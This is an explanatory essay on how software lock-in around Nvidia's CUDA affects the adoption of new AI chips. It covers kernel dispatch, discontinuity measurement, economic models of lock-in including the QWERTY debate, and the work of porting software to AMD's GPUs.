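# Software lock-in, the hardware lottery and the adoption of new computing hardware for AI

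## From a better device to cheaper AI computing

Nearly all large AI models run on chips that specialise in the arithmetic such models need, and programmers have written much of the software for those chips with the products of Nvidia, an American chip designer, in mind. By late 2025, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, dates from 2006 and now includes a language, a compiler, libraries of ready-made programs and many tools. Engineers have spent years learning to program these chips, and researchers have shaped their models to suit them. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the phrase "hardware lottery" to describe ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and not on merit. The result can be lock-in, where users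 stay with a product because the expense and effort of leaving would outweigh the benefits of a better alternative.

Physicists and engineers are working on processors that compute with light, with continuously varying currents, or with circuits loosely modelled on nerve cells. If one of these turned out to be far better than anything Nvidia sells, the cost of AI computing might drop suddenly, giving developers many years' worth of progress in one. Or a lack of software and skills might hold the new device back for so long that the gain came gradually or not at all. Several things make it easier to switch to new hardware: compilers that produce code for many chips, companies that design chips for their own data centres, buyers large enough to pay for new software themselves, and AI agents that rewrite programs for a new chip.

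### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, take every row of A with every column of B, multiply the numbers pairwise and add up the products:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ

Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. Matrix multiplication is a basic building block of neural networks, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains. It accounts for almost all the arithmetic in training and running large models, according to the worklog *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*.

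The central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, does this slowly. Engineers design a CPU to finish one sequence of instructions (a thread) as fast as possible, and it can run a few tens of threads in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of slower threads in parallel. It devotes more of its transistors to processing data and fewer to caching data and controlling the flow of instructions, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to CUDA programming. Matrix multiplication suits a GPU because no entry of C depends on any other.

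People call GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium accelerators, or AI chips, although only GPUs were originally made to draw 3D scenes. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, defines such chips by their high speed and efficiency in AI calculations, which come at the expense of speed and efficiency in other calculations.

To multiply two matrices, A and B, a researcher writes one line of Python, `torch.mm(A, B)`. This line uses PyTorch, a framework, which is a software library for building models without programming the chip directly. `mm` is an operator, a mathematical operation that the framework offers. The line doesn't specify a chip, so PyTorch has to find which chip holds the numbers and start the right kernel there. A kernel is a small program specific to one kind of chip.

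PyTorch's dispatcher makes the match. Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains it by building a toy version from scratch. At its centre is a table that maps pairs of operator and device to kernels. Red Hat's *Understanding ATen* (2026) shows that the declaration for plain addition lists separate functions for CPUs, CUDA and Apple's graphics chips.

Whoever brings a new chip to PyTorch must therefore fill in a table of operators, which Orenstein says number in the thousands. Not every operator needs its own kernel. The framework's designers can require a core set and build the rest from it. For instance, a batch of matrix multiplications can run as a loop over single ones. Operators the chip lacks altogether can run on the CPU. Both shortcuts give correct results, but often slowly. If neither is available, the program stops with an error.

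On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch multiplies matrices using cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. On a GPU from Nvidia's competitor AMD, it uses AMD's rocBLAS, as a developer explained in the forum thread *Matrix multiplication source code?*. cuBLAS contains many kernels and picks one based on the size of the matrices, according to the teaching site Mochi Lab. The kernel divides the output matrix C into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads. In the procedure Nvidia teaches, the group loads matching pieces of the input matrices A and B, multiplies them on the GPU's tensor cores (circuits for small matrix products), and adds the result to a running total. It repeats this for each pair of pieces, then writes the finished tile to memory.

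A chip's speed depends heavily on how well the kernel is written. The blogger kathsucurry (2025) wrote eight versions of a kernel for the same multiplication on one consumer GPU, an RTX 5070 Ti. The simplest ran at 2.05 trillion operations a second, about 6% of cuBLAS's speed on the same chip. Having each thread compute a small block of outputs raised the figure from 11% to 63%, and five further refinements in how the kernel fetches and arranges data brought it to 96%. Poor software can therefore make a chip look fifteen times worse than it is, and a newcomer with hardware twice as good as Nvidia's can easily perform worse.

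People write kernels in a language such as C++, but a chip executes only the commands in its own instruction set, so a compiler still has to translate the kernels. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how Nvidia's compiler does this in two stages. The compiler first turns the C++ into PTX, an instruction set for an imaginary GPU, and then turns the PTX into binary commands for a real one. Real Nvidia GPUs have different instruction sets from one generation to the next, but the second stage can wait until the program starts on the user's machine, so a program from 2018 can run on an Nvidia GPU from 2025.

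Code that runs on a new chip does not necessarily run fast. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a programmer ran a kernel design for the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, on the H100 of 2022. Speed rose from 21 to 32 trillion operations a second, about 4% of what Nvidia's cuBLAS library achieved on the H100. Nvidia optimises its libraries for each new chip design, so customers who rely on them seldom notice this problem.

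### Four milestones

An announcement that a new chip beats the GPU can mean four quite different things.

A claim of a better device may refer to a laboratory result, in which the device performs some operation, perhaps a small matrix product, faster or with less energy than the circuits in established chips. Nobody can buy the device yet, and the measurement may leave out the memory, data links and many other parts that a working computer needs.

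A new chip that customers can buy or rent may do more per dollar than a GPU on one particular job, such as answering requests to one language model. Its makers may have spent months on kernels for just that job. By this point, the chip has usually lost some of the advantage it showed in the laboratory, because it speeds up only part of the job. If matrix products take 80% of the running time and the new chip does them ten times faster, the other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job runs about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast multiplier would make the job only five times faster.

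It is harder for a product to stay cheaper once software costs are included. It has to cost less across everything a user runs, even after adding the cost of porting (making software written for one chip run correctly and fast on another), testing, and the time engineers lose while learning to use it.

A change in the market average is a change in the average price-performance of all the AI computing that people buy. Price-performance is the useful computation they get per dollar, counting purchase and running costs.

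AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, met the same ambiguity with cotton gins. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* considers measures such as the cotton a gin could process per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton that users gin in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the prevalence of gins. An invention could greatly improve the laboratory measure but barely change the cost.

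Chips already in use show how far apart a better product and a better average can be. To get the average for a quarter, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. Set the H100 at its 2025 price to 1. In the last quarter of 2025 Google's TPU v6e then stood at 5.9, and the average over all purchases works out at about 2.3. But the TPU v6e took only 1.6 billion dollars out of roughly 60 billion. Leave it out of the sum and the average falls by about 4%. (The comparison flatters the TPU somewhat, since Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's own profit.)

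What has to happen before a device that performs better in the laboratory changes the market average, and how much of its advantage remains by then?

### Ten years of progress at once

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years, as the time the previous trend would have taken to get from the last data point to the new one, minus the time that actually passed. In the group's example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large.

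Price-performance improvements compound. If price-performance improves 35% a year, it improves by a factor of 1.35¹⁰, or about 20, in ten years. At that rate, a chip that made AI computing 20 times cheaper overnight would be a ten-year discontinuity. Epoch AI's current estimate is higher, at 49% a year since 2023, and its *Trends in AI* still listed that figure in November 2026. At 49% a year, the ten-year factor is about 54.

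The estimate uses only twelve quarters of data, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Comparing chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Factor for a ten-year jump | What a 20-fold jump is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Epoch AI, chip generations since the early 2010s | 16 | 10.8 years |
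| 35% | The example above | 20 | 10.0 years |
| 36% | Epoch AI, low end of the interval since 2023 | 22 | 9.7 years |
| 49% | Epoch AI, central estimate since 2023 | 54 | 7.5 years |
| 66% | Epoch AI, high end of the interval since 2023 | 159 | 5.9 years |

A large discontinuity, at 35% a year, would take a factor of about ten trillion. Only the moderate kind is worth discussing.

The size of a discontinuity can depend greatly on which earlier trend it is measured against. The average that Epoch AI tracks rose by just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Anyone who took 6% as the trend would count one such doubling as twelve years of progress in a single year, and so as an eleven-year discontinuity, even though the only change was a new product generation. To avoid this error, AI Impacts checks whether the earlier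 trend was clear enough for a new point to depart from it, and calls only the jumps that pass this test "robust".

The 49% figure is also an imperfect proxy for price-performance. It includes the chip's price but not electricity, and it counts peak arithmetic, which can differ greatly from useful work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

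Past technologies give some reason to expect fewer jumps in the market average than in the laboratory. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. Of 6 trends in what it calls product performance proxies, which are closer to measuring how well a product serves its purpose, 2 had such a jump, and neither was large. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts had only weak evidence on their cost-effectiveness and could not establish that they improved it at all. The sample is small and was not random. Still, laboratory advances are typically improvements in a feature, and jumps seem to be less common in cost.

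Whether a better chip causes a discontinuity depends largely on how quickly buyers switch to it. If a new chip has *r* times the price-performance of everything else and takes a share *s* of spending, it multiplies average price-performance by 1 + *s*(*r* − 1). A chip 54 times better than the rest raises the average by about half with 1% of spending, 6.3-fold with 10%, and 54-fold only with all of it. If the average climbs 54-fold in even steps over five years, each year brings two years of progress at the old rate. Measured yearly, this is five one-year discontinuities and no ten-year jump, although progress has doubled in speed. Lock-in could therefore remove a discontinuity by slowing the switch to the new chip, without preventing it.

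Old machines are a smaller obstacle. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so chips less than a year old supply some 70% of it. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown at a rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, the share would settle at 60%. Once buyers have changed their orders, the average over all working chips follows within a year or two.

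### Three distances from Nvidia's GPUs

The more a new chip differs from the incumbent, the more developers have to rebuild of the software path from `torch.mm` to the chip.

The nearest case is another GPU, usually AMD's. It also runs thousands of threads in groups, so programmers can keep their approach and much of their code. AMD supplies ROCm, a mostly open-source counterpart to CUDA. The line of PyTorch stays the same, but the dispatcher's entry points to a different library, and a different compiler produces the instructions. Most of the work is in making the kernels fast. The A100 design that reached 4% on the H100 suggests how much work that can take, even between closely related GPUs.

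Another kind of digital accelerator, such as a TPU or a Trainium, is a bigger change from a GPU. It multiplies the same kind of numbers, so a model's results should match those from a GPU apart from rounding. But it is organised differently, so a kernel that assigns tiles to groups of GPU threads has no direct equivalent on it. Somebody has to write a new compiler and new kernels, and model developers may have to adjust their matrix sizes to keep the chip busy.

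Devices with different physics or a different way of handling numbers are the furthest away. They include photonic, analog and brain-inspired processors, as well as digital chips whose number format is unusual enough to change a model's output. On these devices, the same operator may give a different result. An analog multiplier adds some noise to the product, so `torch.mm(A, B)` no longer gives quite the same C, and developers may have to retrain or redesign a model before they can tell whether the device is any good.

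## When switching to new hardware pays

Rebuilding software for a new chip takes money and time, so a buyer may reasonably decide not to switch. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1980s, mostly with typewriters, telephones and video recorders in mind. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of this work, distinguishes switching costs, which tie buyers to their own past purchases, from network effects, which tie them to what other people buy. A company with a million lines of CUDA code faces a switching cost. A start-up with no code may still choose Nvidia because of a network effect, since so many others use its chips that the libraries are better and engineers are easier to hire.

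### How a market settles on one technology

Network effects can decide a market almost by accident. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out a model of this that Arthur's 1989 article made famous. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks a technology for good. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. But each adopter makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers, because people improve it as they gain experience with it.

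Suppose that when neither A nor B has any users, buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 6.5, and buyers who prefer B do the reverse. Suppose also that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first, all buyers follow their own taste, and A's lead rises and falls at random. Once A is four users ahead, its lead outweighs the 3.5 by which the other group prefers B, so they buy A too, and from then on the lead only grows. The same happens in reverse if B gets four users ahead.

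*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* reduces this competition to the "gambler's ruin" problem of probability theory. When A leads by *d* users, its chance of ending up with the whole market is (*d* + 4)/8. That chance starts at 50% and reaches 87.5% if the first three buyers all happen to lean towards A. On average, the market locks in after 16 purchases. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order they would arrive in, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one.

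The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A is initially worth 10 to every buyer and B is worth 7, but each purchase of A raises its value by 1, while each purchase of B raises its value by 2. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after. By the fifth buyer, A is worth 14 and B is still worth 7, though B would be worth 15 if the first four had bought it. A small subsidy for B will not close the gap of 7, which widens with every purchase of A.

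The model fits AI chips only partly. In Arthur's model, buyers cannot wait, do not look ahead and are all the same size, and sellers cannot cut prices to win them over. One technology is also sure to take the whole market only if the benefit of having more users keeps growing. If the benefit levels off, as Arthur points out, two technologies can share the market. This may well happen with chips, since a library of matrix routines that already has many users gains little from one more. A challenger would then need only enough users to get good libraries, which is far fewer than Nvidia has.

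Expectations matter as well as past sales. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, point out that people choose a computer partly for the software they expect to be available, and that more software appears for computers that sell well. In an example of their model with invented numbers, two firms make identical machines at the same cost. Everybody expects the first firm to get all the users, and so expects software worth 14 for its machine and none for the other. The first firm charges 12 above cost. Its customers are still 2 better off than with a bare machine sold at cost, so the second firm could attract them only by selling at a loss. It sells nothing, and the expectation comes true. Because the machines are identical, the second firm would have won all the users if everybody had expected it to.

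Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. By that logic, AMD gains from making CUDA code easy to move to its GPUs, and Nvidia has little reason to help. But network effects do not always protect the incumbent. Their later paper, *Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (1992), gives conditions under which a market moves to a new, incompatible technology too readily.

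### QWERTY and its critics

The standard example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were introducing designs that had no type bars to jam.

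Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, and employers in turn bought it because most typists knew it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while new mechanisms had made it cheap for a manufacturer to change the order of the keys, so makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY. David calls the typists' memory of the keys "software", and the comparison with chips is close because AMD also found it easier to accommodate programmers' habits than to change them.

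Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the new skill elsewhere. The US Navy tried retraining typists in the 1940s on a keyboard layout that August Dvorak helped design. David reports that their faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

If that is right, businesses ignored an extraordinary investment for decades. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Farrell and Klemperer explain that, on this reading, any disadvantage may be as small as a few percent, in which case a trained typist would be right not to switch. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in in laboratory markets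 in 2009 and found no case of buyers staying with an inferior product. Researchers still disagree about the keyboard itself. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found that the layout's origins strongly support David's side, but Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching two misconceptions.

People learning to type have nothing to unlearn, yet they choose QWERTY. Farrell and Klemperer use this to estimate the strength of the network effect. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY slows them by 5%, being able to use the common layout must be worth at least 1% of their earnings. If QWERTY is not slower, their choice is not evidence of such a benefit.

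The critics' reply weakens any argument that uses QWERTY as evidence about CUDA. QWERTY, the most famous example of a market stuck with a much worse product, may not be a real example, so anyone who predicts that software will keep buyers from adopting a much better chip needs figures for the cost of porting and the gain from it. Even so, buyers may not switch. A company that stays with Nvidia because leaving would cost more than it saves is making an efficient decision, given the software that exists, but that decision still delays the fall in the cost of computing.

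How much better new hardware must be to justify switching depends on how many chips the buyer needs, because porting software to it costs much the same for a hundred chips as for a million. When Andy Grove ran the chip maker Intel, his rule of thumb was that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed, but no single number can be right for every buyer.

### A switching rule for one buyer

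Suppose a buyer spends *S* dollars a year on computing. A new device offers *g* times the computing per dollar on paper, but its software realises only a fraction *u* of that advantage, so the real advantage is *a* = *gu*. Computing that used to cost *S* now costs *S*/*a*. If the advantage lasts *T* years and porting costs *F*, switching pays when

*T* × *S* × (1 − 1/*a*) > *F*

A hypothetical device with *g* = 3 and *u* = 0.5 has *a* = 1.5 and saves the buyer a third of its spending. If porting costs $100 million and the advantage lasts one year, the buyer breaks even at *S* = $300 million. A buyer that spends $10 billion a year, which is less than the largest buyers spend, recovers the porting cost in about 11 days, while one that spends $10 million a year would need 30 years.

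If *u* is below 1/*g*, the device is worse than the incumbent in practice and nobody should switch.

Buyers can pay to raise *u*. Suppose that another $100 million of work on kernels lifts it from 0.5 to 0.8. The real advantage goes from 1.5 to 2.4, and the saving from 33% to 58% of spending. That extra work pays for itself within a year for anyone who spends over $400 million. Large buyers can therefore get more out of the same chip than small ones, in addition to recovering the basic porting cost sooner. (AI agents that port software are also lowering *F*, which helps small buyers most.)

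The rule understates the gain from very large advantages because it assumes that the buyer wants a fixed amount of computing. The saving can then never exceed *S*, so a buyer that spends $50 million a year could not recover $100 million in one year even if the device were free. But people use more computing when it gets cheaper. If the buyer would spend the same sum whatever the price, the yearly gain is *S* × ln *a*. This raises the gain from 33% to 41% of spending when *a* = 1.5, and from 98% to about 400% when *a* = 54.

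### How delay erodes a lead

Nvidia keeps improving its chips while others write software for the challenger. If the incumbent's price-performance improves at a yearly rate *r* and the challenger stands still, a lead of *a* lasts

ln *a* / ln(1 + *r*) years.

If competing hardware improves by 35% a year, a new device's threefold lead lasts about 3.7 years and a 1.5-fold lead about 1.4 years. At 49% a year, Epoch AI's central estimate of recent progress, those leads last 2.8 years and one year. Software that realises only half of a device's advantage shortens its lead by 2.3 years at the 35% rate, regardless of how large the advantage is.

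The yearly saving also shrinks as the incumbent catches up. Added up over the whole life of the lead, it comes to

*S* × (ln *a* − 1 + 1/*a*) / ln(1 + *r*).

The table applies this to a porting cost of $100 million and an incumbent that improves by 35% a year.

| Real advantage at launch | Time needed for porting | Lead left after porting | Total saving, in years of spending | Break-even spending per year |
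|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3.7 years | 1.44 | $69 million |
| 3 | 1 year | 2.7 years | 0.83 | $121 million |
| 1.5 | None | 1.4 years | 0.24 | $416 million |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.4 years | 0.018 | $5.6 billion |

A year of porting weakens the case for switching far more when the new hardware's advantage is small. It less than doubles the break-even point if the advantage is threefold, but raises it more than thirteenfold if the advantage is 1.5-fold. In the latter case, the total saving of a buyer that spends $10 billion a year drops from $2.4 billion to about $180 million. Timing also matters in a related model in *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and Technology* (2015), where a firm sometimes keeps an old technology although a better one exists, and prefers whichever of two technologies of equal value to society pays off earlier.

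A challenger that also improves keeps its lead longer. If it improves by 20% a year and Nvidia by 35%, a 1.5-fold lead lasts 3.4 years instead of 1.4, and if it matches Nvidia's pace, the lead lasts indefinitely. But new generations of chips need new kernels to run fast, so the buyer may have to pay part of the porting cost again with each generation.

The number of years existing hardware would need to catch up with a new chip measures both how long the chip's lead lasts and how large a discontinuity it is. If existing hardware improves by 35% a year, a 20-fold advantage is a ten-year jump. If porting software takes two years and all buyers then switch at once, that jump shrinks to eight years. The same delay would eliminate a 1.5-fold advantage. Slow software development is therefore a good reason to doubt that modest improvements will show up as jumps, but a much weaker reason to doubt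 that enormous ones will.

### Risk, supply and waiting for others

The switching rule assumes that the port will work. If a port has a one-in-four chance of working, the expected saving falls to a quarter, and the break-even point in the first example rises from $300 million to $1.2 billion. A buyer can limit this risk by porting one model first. It is harder to guard against the device's maker going bankrupt and leaving the buyer with software for a chip that nobody produces.

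Limited supply can be just as much of an obstacle, because *S* should include only the spending that the new device can replace. If the maker can deliver only enough devices to replace $200 million of a $10 billion budget, then at *a* = 1.5 the buyer saves $67 million in a year, which is less than the port costs. The maker may be unable to finance a larger production run until it has customers.

The incumbent can also respond by cutting its price. If Nvidia charged a third less, a challenger's 1.5-fold advantage in performance per dollar would vanish, and buyers could keep their old software. Lock-in might then keep the challenger from selling anything, but its arrival would still have improved the market average, because each dollar spent on Nvidia's chips would buy 1.5 times as much AI computing.

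Buyers may also wait for one another. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a comparison with penguins, which want to dive for fish but worry that the first one in is the most likely to meet a predator. They also describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which buyers may never switch, even though all of them would gain if they all did. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a month while both use the old platform and 12 once both use the new one. A company alone on the new platform earns 4, and one alone on the old platform earns 9. Both plan to switch on the same day, but delays are unpredictable, so each is equally likely to go first. By postponing a little, a company avoids losing 6 a month if it would have been first and gives up 3 a month if it would have been second. On average it gains by postponing, so both companies keep putting off the switch.

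Fast growth and the presence of large buyers make such a standstill less likely in the AI chip market. Farrell and Klemperer note that fast growth makes existing users less important relative to new ones, and most AI computing capacity is less than a year old. They also argue that large buyers suffer less from moving alone and are better at getting others to follow.

Suppose the first buyer to port publishes its kernels, so that anyone who waits a year pays $25 million to port instead of $100 million. If the new hardware has a threefold advantage and the incumbent improves by 35% a year, buyers that spend between $30 million and $123 million a year do better to wait. Buyers that spend above that range lose more by waiting than they save on porting, so they do better to go first.

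## What CUDA contains and who knows how to use it

To stop using Nvidia's GPUs, a company has to replace every part of CUDA that its programs use. NVIDIA's annual report (2026) describes hundreds of specialised libraries built on the programming language, and other organisations have built frameworks and serving programs on those libraries. AMD has spent years producing counterparts.

| Job | Nvidia | AMD |
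|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| Multiplying matrices | cuBLAS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt |
| Other neural-network operations | cuDNN | MIOpen, AITER |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | RCCL |
| Finding out why a program is slow | Nsight Compute, Nsight Systems | rocprofv3 |

A missing part is easy to notice because the program stops, but a poor substitute may run at half speed or give wrong answers without warning.

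### Translating CUDA code

HIP resembles CUDA so closely that software can translate most programs automatically. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an account by engineers at Meta and AMD, describes two tools that do this. hipify-clang translates CUDA code during compilation, while hipify_torch uses fixed rules to rewrite the source files beforehand. Most CUDA programs then run on AMD's GPUs with little manual work. If a program calls an obscure CUDA library that has no AMD version, Meta's AI agents can write a small substitute.

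The translated program keeps its old design, however, which may suit only Nvidia's chips. A GPU runs its threads in groups of fixed size, and all threads in a group carry out the same instruction at once. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads, while those of AMD's MI350 generation have 64. Suppose a kernel copies short rows out of a large table, with one group assigned to each row, and a row needs only 32 threads. Every thread is then busy on an Nvidia GPU, but half the threads in each group are idle on AMD's MI350X.

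Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a kernel for recommendation models. They made each group of 64 behave like two groups of 32 so that it could copy two rows at once, which made the kernel 1.16 to 1.24 times as fast. The speedup was less than double because the kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory.

The wrong group size can also make the result wrong. A group of 32 threads can add up 32 numbers by folding the list in half five times. With 64 numbers, five folds leave two partial sums, and a kernel that keeps only the first leaves half the numbers out of the total.

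Some differences between the chips matter far more than group size. The MI350X has eight computing chiplets, each with its own cache, which must coordinate whenever threads on different chiplets change the same number. On kernels where many threads do this, Zhang and colleagues measured the MI350X at less than a tenth of the speed of Nvidia's B200. One such kernel checks row numbers and counts the invalid ones. In the translated code, every thread that found an invalid number added its count to one shared total, which could mean a million additions per batch. The engineers had each block of 1,024 threads add up its own counts first, which left about a thousand additions to the shared total. With 10% of the row numbers invalid, the time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds. With 20% invalid, the rewritten kernel made the MI350X 1.75 times as fast as the B200, so the translated code had been a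 misleading test of the chip.

Nvidia's intermediate code, PTX, lets old programs run on new Nvidia GPUs. AMD's compiler normally produces instructions for particular chips, so developers have to add support for each new chip before their software will run on it. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a July 2026 test version of the model-serving program SGLang for AMD's newest GPU, the MI455X. Its communication library supported only the two previous GPU generations, so one of the main ways to spread a model over many machines did not work.

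AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X before it, whereas Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs stay close to the previous Blackwell generation. One change in the MI455X is a switch from groups of 64 threads to groups of 32. Translated CUDA code should fit the new chip better, but AMD's engineers now have to rewrite their best kernels, which they had tuned for the old size.

### Matrices, attention and communication

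SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, has published several assessments of AMD's software. The first, *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), reports a five-month comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. The MI300X was rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion. On matrices of the sizes that Meta used to train its Llama 70B model, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion and the H100 about 720 trillion. The MI300X was therefore about 14% slower, although its rated speed was 32% higher. In the switching rule, ignoring the difference in price, *g* was 1.32 and *u* only about 0.65. The MI300X reached this speed only with a special version of the software that one of AMD's senior engineers had put together by hand, and the public version was slower.

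One reason was that AMD's libraries chose the wrong kernel for most matrix sizes, while Nvidia's usually chose well. Users could correct this with a tuning step, but it took an hour or two, and they had to repeat it after even small changes to their code. PyTorch also has two common commands for multiplying matrices, and on AMD's GPUs the more widely used one mistakenly called the slower library, rocBLAS, while the other called the faster hipBLASLt. AMD fixed the mistake during 2024, after bug reports from SemiAnalysis.

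AMD's matrix library has since improved. Zhang and colleagues describe a mathematical model, Origami, that picks tile sizes within microseconds and reaches 93% of the speed of exhaustive tuning. On Meta's recommendation models, the MI350X still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the B200 to multiply matrices. Part of the gap is due to hardware, since the MI350X has no circuits for the TF32 number format and must emulate it with three multiplications. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to cuBLAS being more mature, especially for matrices of irregular sizes.

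Matrix multiplication stays the same from year to year, but researchers keep inventing new variants of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the rest of the text. Each variant needs a fast kernel. FlashAttention, a popular set of such kernels, was released for CUDA, and an optimised version took several quarters to reach ROCm (Patel, Chen and Nishball, *AMD 2.0*, 2025). In the 2024 tests, the Nvidia GPUs were over 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X on Mistral 7B, a model that relates each word only to nearby text. PyTorch's tool for attention variants did not yet work properly on AMD's chips.

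Training with 8-bit numbers is normally faster than training with 16-bit numbers, and it is common at leading laboratories. On the MI300X, 8-bit training crashed at first, and when it did run, it was slower than 16-bit training.

GPUs that train a model together also have to exchange results constantly. AMD based its library for this, RCCL, on Nvidia's NCCL. In 2024, with 32 GPUs and messages of typical size, the MI300X machines exchanged data at half the speed of the H100 machines, although some of that gap came from the network hardware. RCCL had also inherited assumptions about Nvidia's chips. One of NCCL's methods sends data in 128-byte pieces, but AMD's caches use 64-byte lines, so each piece straddled two lines. When Zhang and colleagues changed to 64-byte pieces, two common operations ran twice as fast. With this and other changes, they brought RCCL from half of NCCL's speed to within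 10–15% of it.

### Profilers and PyTorch

Engineers find faults like these with profilers, programs that record what a chip is doing at each moment. In 2024, Nvidia included its profilers in its ready-made software packages, but AMD's packages had no equivalent. Meta later had to extend its monitoring of AMD's GPUs to match what it had for Nvidia's. It also wrote its own check for silent data corruption, where a chip returns wrong numbers without crashing. The check caught more than twice as many cases as AMD's tool.

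PyTorch hides most of these layers from researchers if somebody has connected them properly. In the 2024 tests, installing Nvidia's version took one line of code, while building AMD's special version took about 60 commands and five hours. PyTorch's developers run automated tests on proposed changes, but before December 2024 they had no MI300X to run them on, so a change could break the software for that chip without anyone noticing. AMD had supplied some of these chips by April 2025. AMD's chips passed 77% of one group of tests, for models whose inputs vary in size, and Nvidia's passed over 90%.

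### From one machine to many

SemiAnalysis's opinion of AMD has changed a great deal since 2024. In the first report, the H100 and H200 beat the MI300X running AMD's public software on all four training tests, and Patel and colleagues encountered no faults specific to Nvidia. Shortly before publication, AMD sent them an unfinished version of its software, with which the MI300X beat both Nvidia GPUs on two of the four models. They expected the improvements to take another quarter or two to reach ordinary users. Nvidia would be selling Blackwell widely by then, so AMD would have lost much of its lead.

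In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported rapid progress at AMD, although Nvidia was improving its communication library too quickly for AMD to keep up. SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* then pointed to a disadvantage for AMD outside the software. Hundreds of small cloud companies rented out Nvidia's GPUs, but few offered AMD's. This kept AMD rental prices high, so Nvidia's GPUs always gave better performance per dollar on rentals of under six months.

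By July 2026, Shan and colleagues, who had given AMD no chance of success in 2024, gave it a great chance if it solved the production problems of its new machines and gave its programmers enough GPUs for testing. In under a month, fixes to AMD's software had made one large model, Kimi K2.5, respond up to 18 times faster on a single machine. The size of the gain also shows how poor the software had been before the fixes. On another model, MiniMax M3, AMD had caught up with the B200.

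But the largest operators now serve each model from several machines. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is a program that collects users' requests, groups them and runs the model on them. For large models, operators now use some machines to process the prompts and others to generate the replies, so that neither job delays the other. The machines have to pass intermediate results across the network. For DeepSeek-R1, these come to about 290 megabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens (pieces of words).

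Operators also spread the model across more GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 contains 256 sub-networks called experts in each of its main layers, and only a few of them process any one token. Each GPU stores 32 experts per layer on a machine with eight GPUs but only four when the model is spread across 64, which frees memory for handling more requests at once. Nvidia reports that this method produced up to 2.28 times the output per GPU on a related model.

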